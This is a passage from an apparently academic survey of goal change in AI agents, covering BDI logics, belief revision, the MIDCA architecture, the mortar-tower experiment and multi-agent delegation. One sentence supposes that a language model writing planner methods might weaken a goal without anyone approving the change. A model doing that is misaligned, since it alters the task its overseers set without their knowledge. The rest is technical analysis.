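Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, based their theory of intention on the *persistent goal*, which an agent may drop only for certain reasons. An agent has a persistent goal p when:

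- it has the goal that p will be true at some point,
- it believes that p is not true yet, and
- it will not drop the goal until it believes that p is true or that p will never be true.

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) call this a fanatical commitment. A relativized commitment ties the goal to a reason, so the agent may also drop the goal when it no longer believes the reason holds. If the van's agent has the goal cold(3) because clinic 3 ordered a vaccine, it may drop the goal once it believes the clinic has cancelled.

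All of these conditions concern the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. An agent that believes a false report of a delivery to clinic 3 may drop its delivery goal while the clinic is still waiting.

A goal that is possible but very costly is harder to handle. Suppose the only way to get a third cold box today is to charter a helicopter for 500 points, and the delivery is worth 10 points. The agent believes neither that clinic 3 has its vaccine nor that it never will, and the clinic still wants the vaccine, so the agent has to keep the goal.

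An engineer could write the cost into the reason, so that the agent wants cold(3) only while the delivery costs less than it is worth. The agent could then drop the goal, but only because someone had worked out the value beforehand. The definition also doesn't limit what counts as a reason, so the agent could just as easily drop a goal that depended on fine weather.

The goal is only that clinic 3 gets its vaccine eventually, so the agent can keep waiting instead of chartering the helicopter without breaking any of the conditions. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with a household robot called Bobby. The first version of Bobby drops each task as soon as someone gives it another. The second keeps its commitments but starts each one at the last moment, so a short delay on the way to the shop leaves its owner and the owner's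 friends without dinner. The third keeps to its schedule but cannot rearrange it, so a three-hour cleaning job at noon makes it miss the shopping at two. An agent therefore needs to commit to a time as well as a goal, and to be able to change the time.

### What carries over from belief change

Logicians have a more developed theory of how beliefs should change. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and it is known as AGM after their initials. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of statements that includes everything that follows from them. There are three ways to change the set:

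- *Expansion* adds a statement and its consequences, without checking for conflicts.
- *Contraction* removes a statement, along with enough others that it no longer follows from the rest.
- *Revision* adds a statement and removes whatever conflicts with it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *AGM Postulates* lists eight conditions that a revision should satisfy. Some of them suit goals better than others:

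| Condition on revised beliefs | Does it suit goals? |
|---|---|
| They include the new statement | Not always, since an agent may refuse a request |
| They include everything that follows from them | No, because a goal can have unwanted consequences |
| If the new statement conflicts with nothing, the agent just adds it | Only if "conflict" covers goals that the agent cannot achieve together |
| They are consistent, if the old beliefs and the new statement each were | Yes for goals the agent is pursuing, but it may have conflicting wishes |
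| Equivalent statements lead to the same result | Yes |

The second condition fails in everyday cases. Someone who intends to have a tooth fixed may know that it will hurt, but does not have the goal of being in pain. Even part of a goal can be unwanted on its own. In an example from *Goal Change* (Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque, 2005), a person wants to be holding a bomb that has been defused. The goal "holding the bomb and the bomb is defused" logically implies "holding the bomb", but an agent that achieved only that part would be in danger.

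Logical consistency is too weak a test for goals, as the van example shows. The three clinics' orders are consistent, because there is a state in which all three clinics have received a cold delivery. An agent that checked only for consistency would accept all three orders, although it has only two cold boxes. An agent needs to check whether a single course of action could achieve all its goals.

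### Adding a goal by request and removing it by cancellation

Shapiro and colleagues built a theory of goal change in the *situation calculus*, a logic in which each situation is a history of actions. The term do(a, s) means the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. The relation K picks out the situations the agent thinks it might be in, and the relation W picks out the situations in which everything it wants has come true. The agent has a goal if the goal holds on every path from a situation in K to a situation in W.

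An agent in this theory gets new goals from requests. When someone requests ψ, the agent removes from W every path on which ψ fails. If it already has the goal "not ψ", it refuses the request and W stays the same. If the requester later cancels, the agent restores W to what it was before the request, then again removes any paths that later requests had ruled out.

In a simplified version of the clinic example, the van's agent will at first accept any of the seven combinations of cold deliveries it can make with two boxes.

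| Event | Combinations in W, by clinics that get a cold delivery |
|---|---|
| Start | None; 1; 2; 3; 1 and 2; 1 and 3; 2 and 3 |
| Clinic 1 requests a cold delivery | 1; 1 and 2; 1 and 3 |
| Clinic 2 requests one | 1 and 2 |
| Clinic 3 requests one | 1 and 2 (the agent refuses) |
| Clinic 2 cancels | 1; 1 and 2; 1 and 3 |

By the time clinic 3 makes its request, the only combination left is one in which it gets no cold delivery. The agent therefore formally has the goal of not giving clinic 3 a cold delivery, although nobody asked for that. This goal is an unwanted consequence, like the pain at the dentist's, but here it makes the agent refuse a clinic's request.

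Clinic 2's cancellation frees a box, but the agent does not go back to clinic 3's request. Because the agent refused that request, the request removed no paths then and removes none now, so clinic 3 has to ask again.

Shapiro and colleagues prove several results about requests:

- A request gives the agent the requested goal unless the agent has a conflicting one.
- A goal survives any action except a cancellation, if the agent knows that the action will not make it false.
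- If an agent accepts a request and the requester then cancels it, the agent returns to exactly the goals it had before. This assumes that nobody made or cancelled another request in between, and that the earlier goals did not depend on the time.

One application of the theory is scheduling meetings. An organizing program asks each participant's agent to adopt the goal of having its owner attend. If anyone declines, the program cancels all its requests, and the agents that had accepted drop the goal.

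The theory covers only this kind of removal, so an agent cannot drop a goal for reasons of its own. It even keeps a goal it knows has become impossible. No path then satisfies everything the agent wants, so any statement is trivially true on every such path, and the agent formally wants everything. *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* (Shapiro and Brewka, 2007) changed the theory so that the agent drops a goal it believes to be impossible. If the agent later decides it was mistaken, it may adopt the goal again.

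### Inactive goals that can return

Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, give the agent a ranked list of goals, which may conflict. After every action or event, the agent works out which of them to pursue:

1. Start with all the futures that are possible given what the agent knows.
2. Take the highest-ranked goal. If it holds in at least one of these futures, make it active and keep only the futures in which it holds.
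3. If it holds in none of them, make it inactive and leave the set of futures as it is.
4. Do the same for each goal further down the list.

In their example, an agent wants to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy, in that order of priority. It knows it could achieve any one of these, but that the PhD is incompatible with being rich and with being happy. It therefore pursues wealth and happiness, and the PhD is inactive. Then it goes bankrupt, and being rich becomes impossible. The PhD is now the highest-ranked goal it can achieve, so it becomes active, and happiness becomes inactive.

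This is close to a logic of deferral, because an inactive goal stays on the list and becomes active again when nothing blocks it. Suppose the van's agent ranks its clinics 1, 2, 3 and must make a cold delivery to each today. If it has only two boxes, the goal cold(3) is inactive. If clinic 2 cancels or a third box becomes available, cold(3) becomes active again without a new request.

If clinic 3 had set no deadline, all three goals would have stayed active, because in some futures the van supplies clinics 1 and 2 today and clinic 3 tomorrow. A planner would then have to choose the delivery dates. If the delivery to clinic 3 is due today, the goal becomes impossible at midnight but stays on the list until the agent explicitly drops it.

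The agent in the example stops pursuing happiness although it has not achieved it and still could. Cohen and Levesque's conditions for a fanatical commitment would forbid this. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that their active goals are less persistent than intentions as the philosopher Michael Bratman describes them. Intentions in Bratman's sense spare an agent from constantly reconsidering its options, but Khan and Lespérance's agent reconsiders everything at every step.

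They say that, in return, the agent maximizes its utility. But a ranking guarantees this only if each goal is worth more than all the lower ones together. For example, the underwater vehicle with 7 units of battery would score less by putting its most valuable site first than by surveying the other two.

### Intentions with values and costs

Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Postulates for revising BDI structures*, bring values and costs back into the theory. Their agent has beliefs, desires and intentions, and each intention pairs an action with the result it should have. The agent also has a value for each set of desires and a cost for sets of actions. It is rational if it meets five conditions:

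1. Its beliefs are consistent.
2. It believes that it can carry out every action it intends.
3. The results it intends are consistent with each other.
4. It does not intend any result that it believes is already true.
5. No other set of intentions that meets these conditions has a higher benefit, which is the value of the desires it would satisfy minus the cost of its actions.

When a belief, desire, value or cost changes, the agent must again choose a set of intentions that meets all five conditions. If several sets are equally good, it picks the one that keeps the most old intentions. If sets still tie, it picks the smallest.

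In their main example, an agent in Paris wants to visit a colleague in London. Taking a taxi to the airport, having a good meal there and flying is worth 1,100 and costs 590, so the benefit is 510. Taking the bus, eating takeaway food and flying is worth 1,035 and costs 540, so the benefit is 495, and the agent plans to take the taxi. The colleague then promises dinner at a fine restaurant in London. The agent will now have a good meal either way, which raises the value of the bus plan to 1,100 and its benefit to 560, so the agent switches to the bus.

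The same example shows how this agent treats an expensive goal. Before the dinner invitation, the best alternative to flying is to stay in Paris and eat at home, which has a benefit of 15. The flight costs 500. Under the fifth condition, the agent should keep its plan until the fare rises above 995, then give up on London even though it could still go. An agent with a fanatical commitment would have to keep the goal at any fare.

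However, the agent prefers old intentions only to break ties, so a one-point gain could make it rearrange its whole plan. Checking whether a better set of intentions exists is also NP-complete.

The agent may also have to obey an order that is not worthwhile by its own values. Grant and colleagues let the agent change its beliefs, costs or desires until obeying the order becomes the rational choice. For example, when the boss tells the agent to phone a customer about a meeting, the agent adds a desire for the meeting and values it at 1,100, as much as all its other desires together. When someone tells the agent not to fly to London, it can stop believing that the flight would get it there.

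These changes make obedience rational, but the second makes the agent's beliefs about the world less accurate. If another traveller asked it how to get to London, it would no longer suggest the flight. A separate rule against flying would have the same effect on the agent's plans without changing its beliefs.

### Revising beliefs and intentions together

In another line of work, wishes and orders cannot change the agent's beliefs. In 2009 Yoav Shoham proposed treating beliefs and intentions as entries in a database. A planner decides what to add, and the database must stay consistent. In 2010 Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham developed this into a formal account of how beliefs and intentions are revised together. Van Zee and colleagues, including Icard and Pacuit, extended the account.

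In van Zee and colleagues' version, an intention is a pair (a, t), meaning that the agent will do action a at time t. The agent's *strong* beliefs do not depend on its plans. Its *weak* beliefs also include whatever follows if it carries out its intentions. If Bobby intends to buy food this morning, it weakly believes that it will be able to cook this afternoon. If Bobby finds that it has too little money, it has to drop the intention to buy food, the weak belief and the intention to cook.

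An agent that intends an action expects the action's effects to come about, but it does not have to believe that the preconditions will hold, as long as it does not believe that they will fail. Bobby can therefore plan a dinner assuming that the guests will come, and drop the plan if it learns that they will not.

Beliefs and intentions are coherent if the agent considers it possible to carry out all its intended actions. Suppose Bobby has enough money for food or for cleaning equipment, but not for both. Writing ◇₀ for "it is possible at time 0 that", Bobby believes:

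◇₀do(food)₀ ∧ ◇₀do(equip)₁ ∧ ¬◇₀(do(food)₀ ∧ do(equip)₁)

Each intention is coherent alone, but the two together are not. The van's agent needed this test, because it checks whether the agent can carry out its intentions together.

A new belief can force an agent to drop intentions, but a new intention must not change the agent's strong beliefs. For example, an agent with two cold boxes cannot make room for a third delivery by deciding that it has three boxes.

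The test can give strange results when an action the agent wants to avoid would let the intentions pass. Van Zee and colleagues imagine that Bobby could rob a bank between the two shopping trips, which makes both purchases possible and the two intentions coherent. If robbery is the only way to carry them out, the database may imply that Bobby will rob the bank, even if Bobby wants to avoid this no matter what.

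*AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective* (2016) proves that any revision method satisfying its postulates is equivalent to one that ranks the possible interpretations of the agent's beliefs and uses a selection function to choose which intentions to keep. The theorem doesn't determine the ranking or the selection function, so two agents could satisfy every postulate and still leave out different clinics.

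*Rational Revision of Group Intentions* (Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to groups and leaves such choices open. In one example, two agents each intend to do the same action, and a new directive requires exactly one of them to do it. Nothing favours either agent, so the method returns both possible repairs. Applied similarly to the van's three orders, it would return three options, each leaving out a different clinic, and someone else would have to choose between them.

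### The beliefs that support a goal

The theories so far mostly concern whether a set of goals is acceptable as a whole. The slides *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics* (Paglieri and Castelfranchi, 2006) instead follow a single goal through four stages. At each stage, certain beliefs must support the goal, or beliefs that would block it must be absent.

| Stage | Beliefs that matter | What could stop the delivery to clinic 3 |
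|---|---|---|
| Active | Something gives the agent a reason for the goal | The clinic cancels its order |
| Pursuable | The goal is not already achieved, bound to come about by itself, or impossible | Another supplier is already on its way |
| Chosen | The cost is acceptable, and no conflicting goal is more valuable or urgent | Clinics 1 and 2 need the two cold boxes more urgently |
| Ready for action | The agent has the skill, the conditions and a suitable means | The road is closed until noon |

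An engineer could use the stages to choose a goal operation. If the clinic cancels, the agent can abandon the goal. If the road is closed until noon, the goal is still good, so the agent should wait or repair its plan. A shortage of boxes affects the third stage, where the agent has to compare goals, so it might defer or replace this one.

Cohen and Levesque's conditions for dropping a persistent goal belong to the first two stages. Cost belongs to the third, so their agent has no grounds for giving up the helicopter. The conditions also do not cover goals that will be achieved without the agent's help, so the agent would still have the goal of supplying clinic 3 while another supplier's van was on its way there.

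In the later article *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics*, Castelfranchi and Paglieri (2007) say that the analysis is not itself formal. The order of the stages is also uncertain, according to the slides, because an agent may plan before it chooses. For example, the van's agent could hardly judge the cost of a delivery without some plan for it.

### Matching the logic to the catalogue

Most of the catalogue's operations have a rough counterpart in these theories:

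| Operation | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|
| Insertion | Expansion, such as accepting a request |
| Specialization, concretion, escalation | Expansion with a stronger condition |
| Generalization, abstraction, erosion | Contraction that keeps a weaker condition |
| Retraction | Contraction, such as a cancelled request |
| Substitution of an equivalent goal | No change, since equivalent goals count as the same |
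| Substitution in the everyday sense | Revision, which adds the new goal and removes whatever conflicts with it |
| Deferral | An inactive goal, or an intention with a later time |
| Abandonment | Dropping a goal from the list for good |

The second and third rows assume that the change passes the entailment test, so that one goal really is weaker than the other.

Forming a new goal is harder to fit into these theories, because a request comes from somebody else. Khan and Lespérance describe a framework by da Costa Pereira and colleagues in which rules derive new desires from the agent's beliefs and existing desires, and the agent drops any desire that no rule still supports. *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2020) presents a formal account based on behavioural science.

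The link between generalization and contraction depends on which outcomes the agent starts to accept. Clinic 3 can end up with a cold delivery, a warm one or nothing, and cold(3) accepts only the first. To contract the goal by cold(3), the agent has to accept at least one of the other two outcomes as well, which it can do in three ways:

| Outcomes accepted after the contraction | New goal | Name in the catalogue |
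|---|---|---|
| Cold or warm | delivered(3) | Generalization |
| Cold or nothing | "A cold delivery or none at all" | None |
| Cold, warm or nothing | No requirement for clinic 3 | Retraction |

If the agent has to keep the parent condition, delivered(3), only the first row is left. Generalization is therefore a contraction that keeps the parent. However, a contraction may add fewer outcomes than generalization does. For example, if warm deliveries could arrive in the morning or the evening, the agent could contract its goal by accepting only the morning ones, while generalization would accept both.

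The second row is the right choice for the vaccine that spoils when warm. The catalogue has no name for this change, because it does not move the goal up a hierarchy or remove it completely. The agent would still deliver the vaccine cold if it could, but it would not make a trip to deliver it warm.

Cancelling a request for cold(3) or dropping cold(3) from the list also removes its parent, delivered(3), unless the agent has delivered(3) as a separate goal. An engineer can easily add that separate goal to Khan and Lespérance's list by placing delivered(3) just below cold(3). When there are too few boxes, cold(3) becomes inactive and the agent makes a warm delivery. When another box turns up, cold(3) becomes active again, so the agent does not have to search its goal trajectory for the original goal. The goal also does not switch back and forth while the number of boxes stays the same.

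However, the agent has to adopt delivered(3) first and then place cold(3) above it. An agent with the goal cold(3) counts as having delivered(3) too, and it cannot adopt a goal it already has. Dropping delivered(3) later would remove both goals, because the agent also drops every goal that implies the one it is dropping.

Someone still has to write these fallback goals in advance. None of these theories includes a hierarchy of predicates or object types, or a scale of values, so an agent cannot use them to find a parent goal or decide how far to lower a number in a goal. Each theory can describe the result of generalization, abstraction or erosion, but none defines the operation that produces it.

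These theories do not cover how an agent searches for a similar goal either. Grant and colleagues' agent counts how many intentions it has kept, so replacing the ordinary flu vaccine with the heat-stable one would be as large a change as replacing it with a typhoid vaccine.

Shapiro and colleagues' theory only partly covers delegation. The van's agent could ask a second van to supply clinic 3, but it would still have the goal itself, because only the clinic can cancel its own request. Both vans might then make the trip.

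## Goal operations in the MIDCA architecture and how they were tested

Cox and his colleagues built their goal operations into the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture (MIDCA), a cognitive architecture like ICARUS. To change its own goals, the program has to notice problems, decide how to respond and then continue working. Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking. One of MIDCA's two cycles acts on the world, and the other monitors the first and can alter it.

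### The cycle that acts on the world

Dannenhauer, Brown and colleagues, in *MIDCA, Version 1.4*, the program's user manual, introduce the first cycle with a simulated chicken called Clucky, which has to cross a road:

| Phase | What it does | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Copies the state of the world into memory | Clucky is on the right side of the road |
| Interpret | Looks for anything unexpected, tries to explain it and forms new goals | The user types in the goal onleft(clucky) |
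| Evaluate | Reviews the current goals and removes any that the agent has achieved | There is nothing to remove yet |
| Intend | Chooses which goals to pursue | The agent commits to onleft(clucky) |
| Plan | Finds a sequence of actions | The plan has one action, crossleft |
| Act | Carries out the next action | Clucky crosses the road |

On the next pass, Perceive records that Clucky is on the left, and Evaluate removes the goal. If the crossing had failed, Interpret could have formed a new goal.

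The Plan phase corresponds to φ in the formal definition and the Act phase to γ, but the Interpret phase performs only part of β. MIDCA chooses between goals in the Intend phase. This phase moves the chosen goals to a separate list and leaves the others pending, whereas β would overwrite one goal with another.

The Interpret phase checks for problems in two ways. The first, a statistical method, counts how often each predicate appears in what MIDCA perceives and flags a problem if the distribution changes significantly. A decision tree learned from examples can then suggest a goal. This approach needs little domain knowledge, but someone has to label the examples, and even a minor change to the world can require a new tree.

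The other way uses stored patterns of cause and effect. In the arson experiment, MIDCA used one such pattern to trace a burning block back to a person who had lit it with some device. Removing either the person or the device would prevent the next fire. MIDCA chose to remove the person, so it formed the goal of arresting the arsonist.

### The cycle that monitors the first

The second cycle has the same structure, but its "world" is the first cycle. In place of sensor readings it receives a *trace*, a record of what went into each phase and what came out. The entry for Plan, for example, contains the state, the goal and the resulting plan. The manual calls this part of the program preliminary, and several of its phases do very little:

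| Phase | What it does in version 1.4 |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Reads the latest part of the trace |
| Interpret | Compares the trace with two expectations that apply in any domain, then uses a hand-written explanation and goal |
| Evaluate | Nothing, because the cycle achieves each of its goals in a single pass |
| Intend | Selects every pending goal |
| Plan | Chooses from three actions: add a module, remove a module or transform a goal |
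| Control | Carries out the whole plan at once |

The second cycle can detect, among other things, that the planner has produced no plan. The goal may be impossible, in which case the agent should consider another goal, or the planner may not be good enough to find a plan that exists, in which case the agent should try another planner. MIDCA 1.3, an earlier version, responded to a missing plan by replacing the planner without first looking for an explanation, which its developers left to future work.

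The published condition for generalization requires a shortage of resources, which helps to separate the two cases. If a tower needs three pieces of mortar, an agent with only one has good reason to change the goal, while an agent that has all three and still finds no plan has reason to suspect the planner.

### Six operations on goals

In 2017 Cox and his co-authors listed six goal operations. Most of them belong to a particular phase of MIDCA:

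| Operation | What the agent does | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Creates a new goal | Interpret |
| Selection | Chooses a goal to pursue from those pending | Intend |
| Change | Replaces a goal with a similar one | Plan, or the second cycle |
| Monitoring | Checks that a goal is still useful | Evaluate |
| Delegation | Gives a goal to another agent | No phase of its own |
| Achievement | Acts to make the goal true | Act |

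Most of the goal transformations in the 1998 catalogue are kinds of goal change, but insertion is a kind of goal formulation. Kondrakunta and colleagues also count abandonment as an extreme case of goal change.

Goal monitoring covers the reason for the goal, whereas the monitors of Veloso and her co-authors covered only the reasons for each step of a plan. *Multi-agent Goal Delegation* (Gogineni, Kondrakunta and Cox, 2021) describes a later design in which the agent attaches rules to the goal itself. When a rule applies, the agent drops the goal or switches to another. In the town-centre example, a rule written in advance could make the planner reconsider the goal once the battle leaves the town.

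Of the six operations, only delegation needs a second agent. It also keeps the original goal unchanged when resources are short, as when the van gives cold(3) to another van. The first agent must work out who could do the job, whether they will accept it and what they need to know.

### Two places to change a goal

MIDCA can change a goal in the planner or in the second cycle. It mainly uses hierarchical planners, which use *methods* to break a task into smaller ones. One of MIDCA's methods for moving a block first checks whether the robot hand is already holding it. If so, the hand only has to put the block in its new place; otherwise, it has to pick the block up first.

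An engineer can write a goal change into a method in the same way, by adding a check for mortar. The method then stacks the block with mortar if it is available and without it otherwise. The engineer can instead let the planner fail and have the second cycle change the goal.

| | Inside the planner | In the second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| When the goal changes | During planning | After the planner fails or logs a warning |
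| Knowledge needed | The engineer writes the change into the planner's methods | The engineer writes the change separately, so it works with any planner |
| Extra computation | No extra cycles | Usually a failed search, a pass through the second cycle and another search |
| Record of the change | Implicit in the methods | Explicit, so the agent can reason about it |

The failed search may be the largest of these drawbacks. A planner can quickly determine that one piece of mortar is not enough for three joints, but on a larger problem it might search for a long time before failing. Comparing the resources with the goal before searching would avoid most of this delay.

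Changing the goal inside a method is faster, but it can leave the rest of the program with the wrong goal. Suppose the agenda still contains stable-on(A, B) after the planner has decided to stack A on B without mortar. Evaluate will find that stable-on(A, B) is false and leave it on the agenda, even though the agent has completed its plan. The engineer therefore has to make sure the method also updates the agenda.

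*Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) cites ChatHTN, a 2025 system by Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo that interleaves symbolic hierarchical planning with approximate planning by a language model. A language model that could write missing methods would reduce the engineer's work, but it might also write a method that weakens a goal without anyone approving the change.

### A tower with too little mortar

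Cox and his co-authors demonstrated the second approach with a tower of four blocks. From bottom to top, the blocks are D, A, C and B. The goal is to join all of them with mortar:

stable-on(A, D) ∧ stable-on(C, A) ∧ stable-on(B, C)

Each joint needs one piece of mortar, and the agent has only one piece. MIDCA responds as follows:

1. Intend selects all three parts of the goal.
2. Plan fails to find a plan, and the trace records the failure.
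3. The second cycle compares the trace with its expectation that the planner will produce a plan containing at least one action.
4. Since there is no such plan, the second cycle adopts a goal of its own, which is to make the tower goal achievable.
5. Its plan for this has one action, transform-goal.
6. Control carries out the action, which generalizes two of the three joints.
7. The first cycle selects the new goal and finds a plan for it.

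The new goal is on(A, D) ∧ on(C, A) ∧ stable-on(B, C). The goal in the fourth step is a meta-goal of the kind that Wilensky proposed in 1981. Strictly speaking, MIDCA never achieves this meta-goal, because a tower with three mortared joints is still impossible without two more pieces of mortar. MIDCA instead gives the first cycle a different, achievable goal.

The expectation in the third step would also help detect a goal that a series of retractions had emptied. The planner would return a plan with no actions, and the second cycle would treat this as a problem. However, the cycle would also raise a false alarm over a new goal that was already true, since the correct plan for such a goal is empty too.

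In the experiments, the agent received one point for each block in a tower and one more for each mortared joint. The full tower would therefore score 4 + 3 = 7 points, and the tower that MIDCA settles for scores 4 + 1 = 5. The same rule gives scores for some other responses:

| Response | Blocks in the tower | Mortared joints | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the original tower, with three pieces of mortar | 4 | 3 | 7 |
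| Weaken two joints | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Weaken all three joints | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Drop two joints and build only B on C | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Keep the original goal and find no plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weakening is better than dropping here because the blocks are worth points even without mortar. Weakening all three joints would waste the one piece of mortar and lose a point, but the published "choose" function could still do so, as with the three clinics.

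The published definitions do not specify which two joints to weaken, and neither does the scoring rule, because the tower scores 5 wherever the mortar goes. The two weakened joints come first in the goal as Cox and his co-authors wrote it, so the program may have weakened joints in that order until there was enough mortar.

MIDCA used its mortar on the top joint, which holds only block B in place. In a real tower the bottom joint would matter more, because three blocks would fall if it slipped. To choose the bottom joint, MIDCA would need information about which joints matter more, and neither the predicate hierarchy nor the score contains it.

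### The experiment with 260 runs

Cox and his co-authors ran MIDCA 260 times, varying the amount of mortar and the number of goals. They compared an agent that could generalize its goals with one whose goals were fixed, and expressed each score as a percentage of the score for using mortar in every joint.

The two agents did equally well when they had enough mortar. When mortar was scarce, the agent that changed its goals scored higher, and the fixed-goal agent's score fell to zero in the hardest cases. With only five pieces of mortar, the gap between their scores widened as the number of goals increased.

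These results show that the program works as intended and that changing goals does no harm when resources are plentiful. They are weaker evidence for how much an agent gains by changing its goals, because the experiment's design gave the fixed-goal agent a score of zero whenever its goal was unachievable. That agent could not build a partly mortared tower, even though the scoring rule would have rewarded one.

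The scoring rule also guaranteed the other agent a good result. A tower of n blocks has n − 1 joints, so its maximum score is 2n − 1. With m pieces of mortar, where m is no more than the number of joints, an agent that weakens the remaining joints scores n + m. Its share of the maximum is:

(n + m) / (2n − 1)

Even with no mortar, this is always more than half. For a tower of four blocks it is 4/7, or 57%. For a tower of 101 blocks, which has 100 joints, it is just over 50%, and five pieces of mortar raise it to only 53%. So whenever one agent completes the tower and the other finds no plan, they differ by more than 50 percentage points.

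A fairer comparison would use a planner that maximizes its score. An engineer could make each block and each mortared joint a soft goal, as in oversubscription planning. In the four-block example, this planner would also build a tower worth 5 points, without changing any goals. If both agents scored the same, the researchers could still compare how long each agent took to plan. They could also test whether each agent used mortar that arrived halfway through the work.

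The experiment also does not show where it is better to change the goal. Although the researchers described the drawbacks of using the planner and the second cycle, they reported scores but not planning times. Timing both designs on the same towers would show how much time the failed search adds in practice.

### Choosing between operations

In the tower example, MIDCA had only one kind of operation to consider. A later line of work tested agents that could respond to the same event in several ways. In 2021 Kondrakunta and colleagues tried a selection procedure in two simulated settings, tower construction and a marine survey. In 2022 they tested the rules described earlier in the same two settings, with more construction trials:

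| | Marine survey | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Search 25 cells for areas with many fish | Build 5 to 10 towers, each 1 to 7 blocks high |
| Unexpected events | Remoras, which are fish that attach themselves to the vehicle, and barriers between cells | An arsonist and a thief |
| Deadline | 600 time units | 100 time units |
| Trials in 2022 | 300 | 2,000 for each agent |

The researchers compared four agents. A "baseline" agent only planned and acted, ignoring every unexpected event. When several operations were possible, a "random" agent picked one at random and a "smart" agent used the rules to pick one. An "ideal" agent worked in a world where nothing went wrong, so its performance gave an upper limit for the others.

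In both settings the baseline agent did worst. The random agent did better but eventually ran out of resources because it chose poorly. The smart agent gradually caught up with the ideal one. The 2022 paper graphs these results as the percentage of goals achieved over time.

The measure counted only the main goals of the task, not those the agent formed in response to events. This is a better test than counting every achieved goal, because an agent could not improve its score by inventing easy goals for itself.

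However, neither baseline was very strong. Picking at random is a poor policy when one operation frees the vehicle from a remora and another sends it to a new cell. A simple fixed rule, such as always dealing with the event and then returning to the task, would be a stronger baseline. If the smart agent also beat that rule, it would be clearer that its advantage comes from weighing the harm, the goals and the resources.

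An example from the marine survey shows how the rules work. A remora attaches itself to the vehicle, slowing it and chipping its paint, so the agent rates the harm as high. It forms the goal of getting free and glides backward to shake off the fish. Later, a barrier blocks the way to the next cell. The agent could form the goal of inspecting the barrier, but it rates the harm as low and selects another cell to survey.

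This second choice doesn't follow from the procedure Kondrakunta and colleagues describe. Under that procedure, the agent treats any event it has not met before as high-risk, and this is its first barrier, so it should form a goal to inspect the barrier. Inspection might also be worthwhile because the vehicle can dive past some barriers, and it can learn whether this is one of them only by stopping to look. The right choice depends on how long an inspection takes and how many later trips it would shorten, and the high or low rating accounts for neither.

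### Giving a goal to another agent

Delegation was still outside the 2022 selection tests, but the same group studied it separately. In the 2021 paper on delegation, the agent makes three main decisions:

1. It decides which goals to give away. It goes through its goals in order of priority, taking the cheapest first when priorities are equal, until it expects to run out of resources. It offers the rest to other agents.
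2. It decides who should get them. It works out the *landmarks* of each goal, which are states that every plan for the goal must pass through, and picks the agent that could reach the first landmark most cheaply.
3. It decides what to tell that agent. It imagines the other agent's plan and passes on any related facts that the other agent may not know.

The second and third decisions require a *theory of mind*, an estimate of what another agent knows and can do. The receiving agent then checks whether it can fit the new goal in with its own goals, and may refuse it.

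Gogineni, Kondrakunta and Cox (2022), in *Multi-agent Goal Delegation Using Theory of Mind*, illustrate goal delegation with an underwater vehicle called Remus, which has to clear mines from two areas. Remus finds more mines between the areas and forms the goal of clearing those too. It does not have time for everything, so it keeps the new goal, which is quicker to achieve, and delegates the second area to Grace, the vehicle that could get there most easily. Remus tells Grace where it has found mines so that Grace can avoid them on the way.

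In one version of the example, Grace has no equipment for clearing mines and refuses the goal. Judging agents by the first landmark alone can make the nearest vehicle look like the best choice even if it cannot finish the job, so the method depends on the other agent's ability to refuse.

The first step, as written, also has a flaw. Before adding another goal, the procedure checks only that some resources are left, not that they are enough for that goal. Suppose Remus has seven hours, and the two areas take four and five hours. After adding the first, it has three hours left, so the procedure also adds the second and delegates nothing. The receiving agent uses the same calculation, so it could accept a goal it doesn't have time to achieve. Checking that each goal fits within the remaining resources before adding it would solve both problems.

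In the 2021 experiment, three simulated vehicles surveyed 25 cells for fish. Remoras slowed the vehicles, and strong currents in two cells swept away and disabled any that entered. In 150 trials, vehicles that used the full method achieved about 80% of their goals within 450 time units, compared with about 40% for vehicles that delegated to a random partner.

Choosing a better partner explains only part of this difference, because the random group also could not share information or refuse a goal. A disabled vehicle in that group might pass its goals to another vehicle without mentioning the current, which could then disable the second vehicle too.

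The 2022 experiments separated these effects. One set used 100 problems involving up to ten simulated planetary rovers. Forty problems came from a planning competition and 60 from the competition's problem generator. The researchers assigned the goals at random, let accidents damage the rovers' equipment, and ran each problem three times for each version of the method.

| How the rovers delegated | Goals achieved |
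|---|---|
| No delegation | About 63% |
| To a random rover | 67% |
| By auction, to the lowest bidder | About 72% |
| To the rover with the lowest estimated cost | About 73% |
| The same, but rovers could refuse | 79% |
| The same, and rovers also shared information | Close to 90% |

Delegating at random added only about 4 percentage points. Choosing the partner by cost added about 6 more, and the right to refuse added another 6. Sharing information added the most, about 11 points.

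The auction was at a disadvantage because bidding took time and its bidders did not share information, but it still did almost as well as choosing the partner by estimated cost. A fair test of theory of mind against auctions would let the bidders share information too.

The random assignment of goals made delegation look especially useful, because many rovers started with goals they were not equipped to achieve and could improve results just by passing them on. If a planner had matched goals to equipment from the start, there would have been less for delegation to correct. Delegation would still have helped after an accident, and tests that began with a sensible assignment would show how much.

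The experiments also leave open how urgent a delegated goal is for the agent that receives it. In these tests, agents put their own goals first. If Grace accepted the mined area but still had several cells to survey for fish, the mines would stay in the shipping lane until Grace finished the survey. Remus waits for an acknowledgement before it returns to its own work, but that does not guarantee that Grace will clear the mines before the ships arrive. To rely on Grace, Remus would need to send a deadline with the goal and leave itself enough time to act if Grace could not meet it.

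## Language-model agents given tasks they cannot complete

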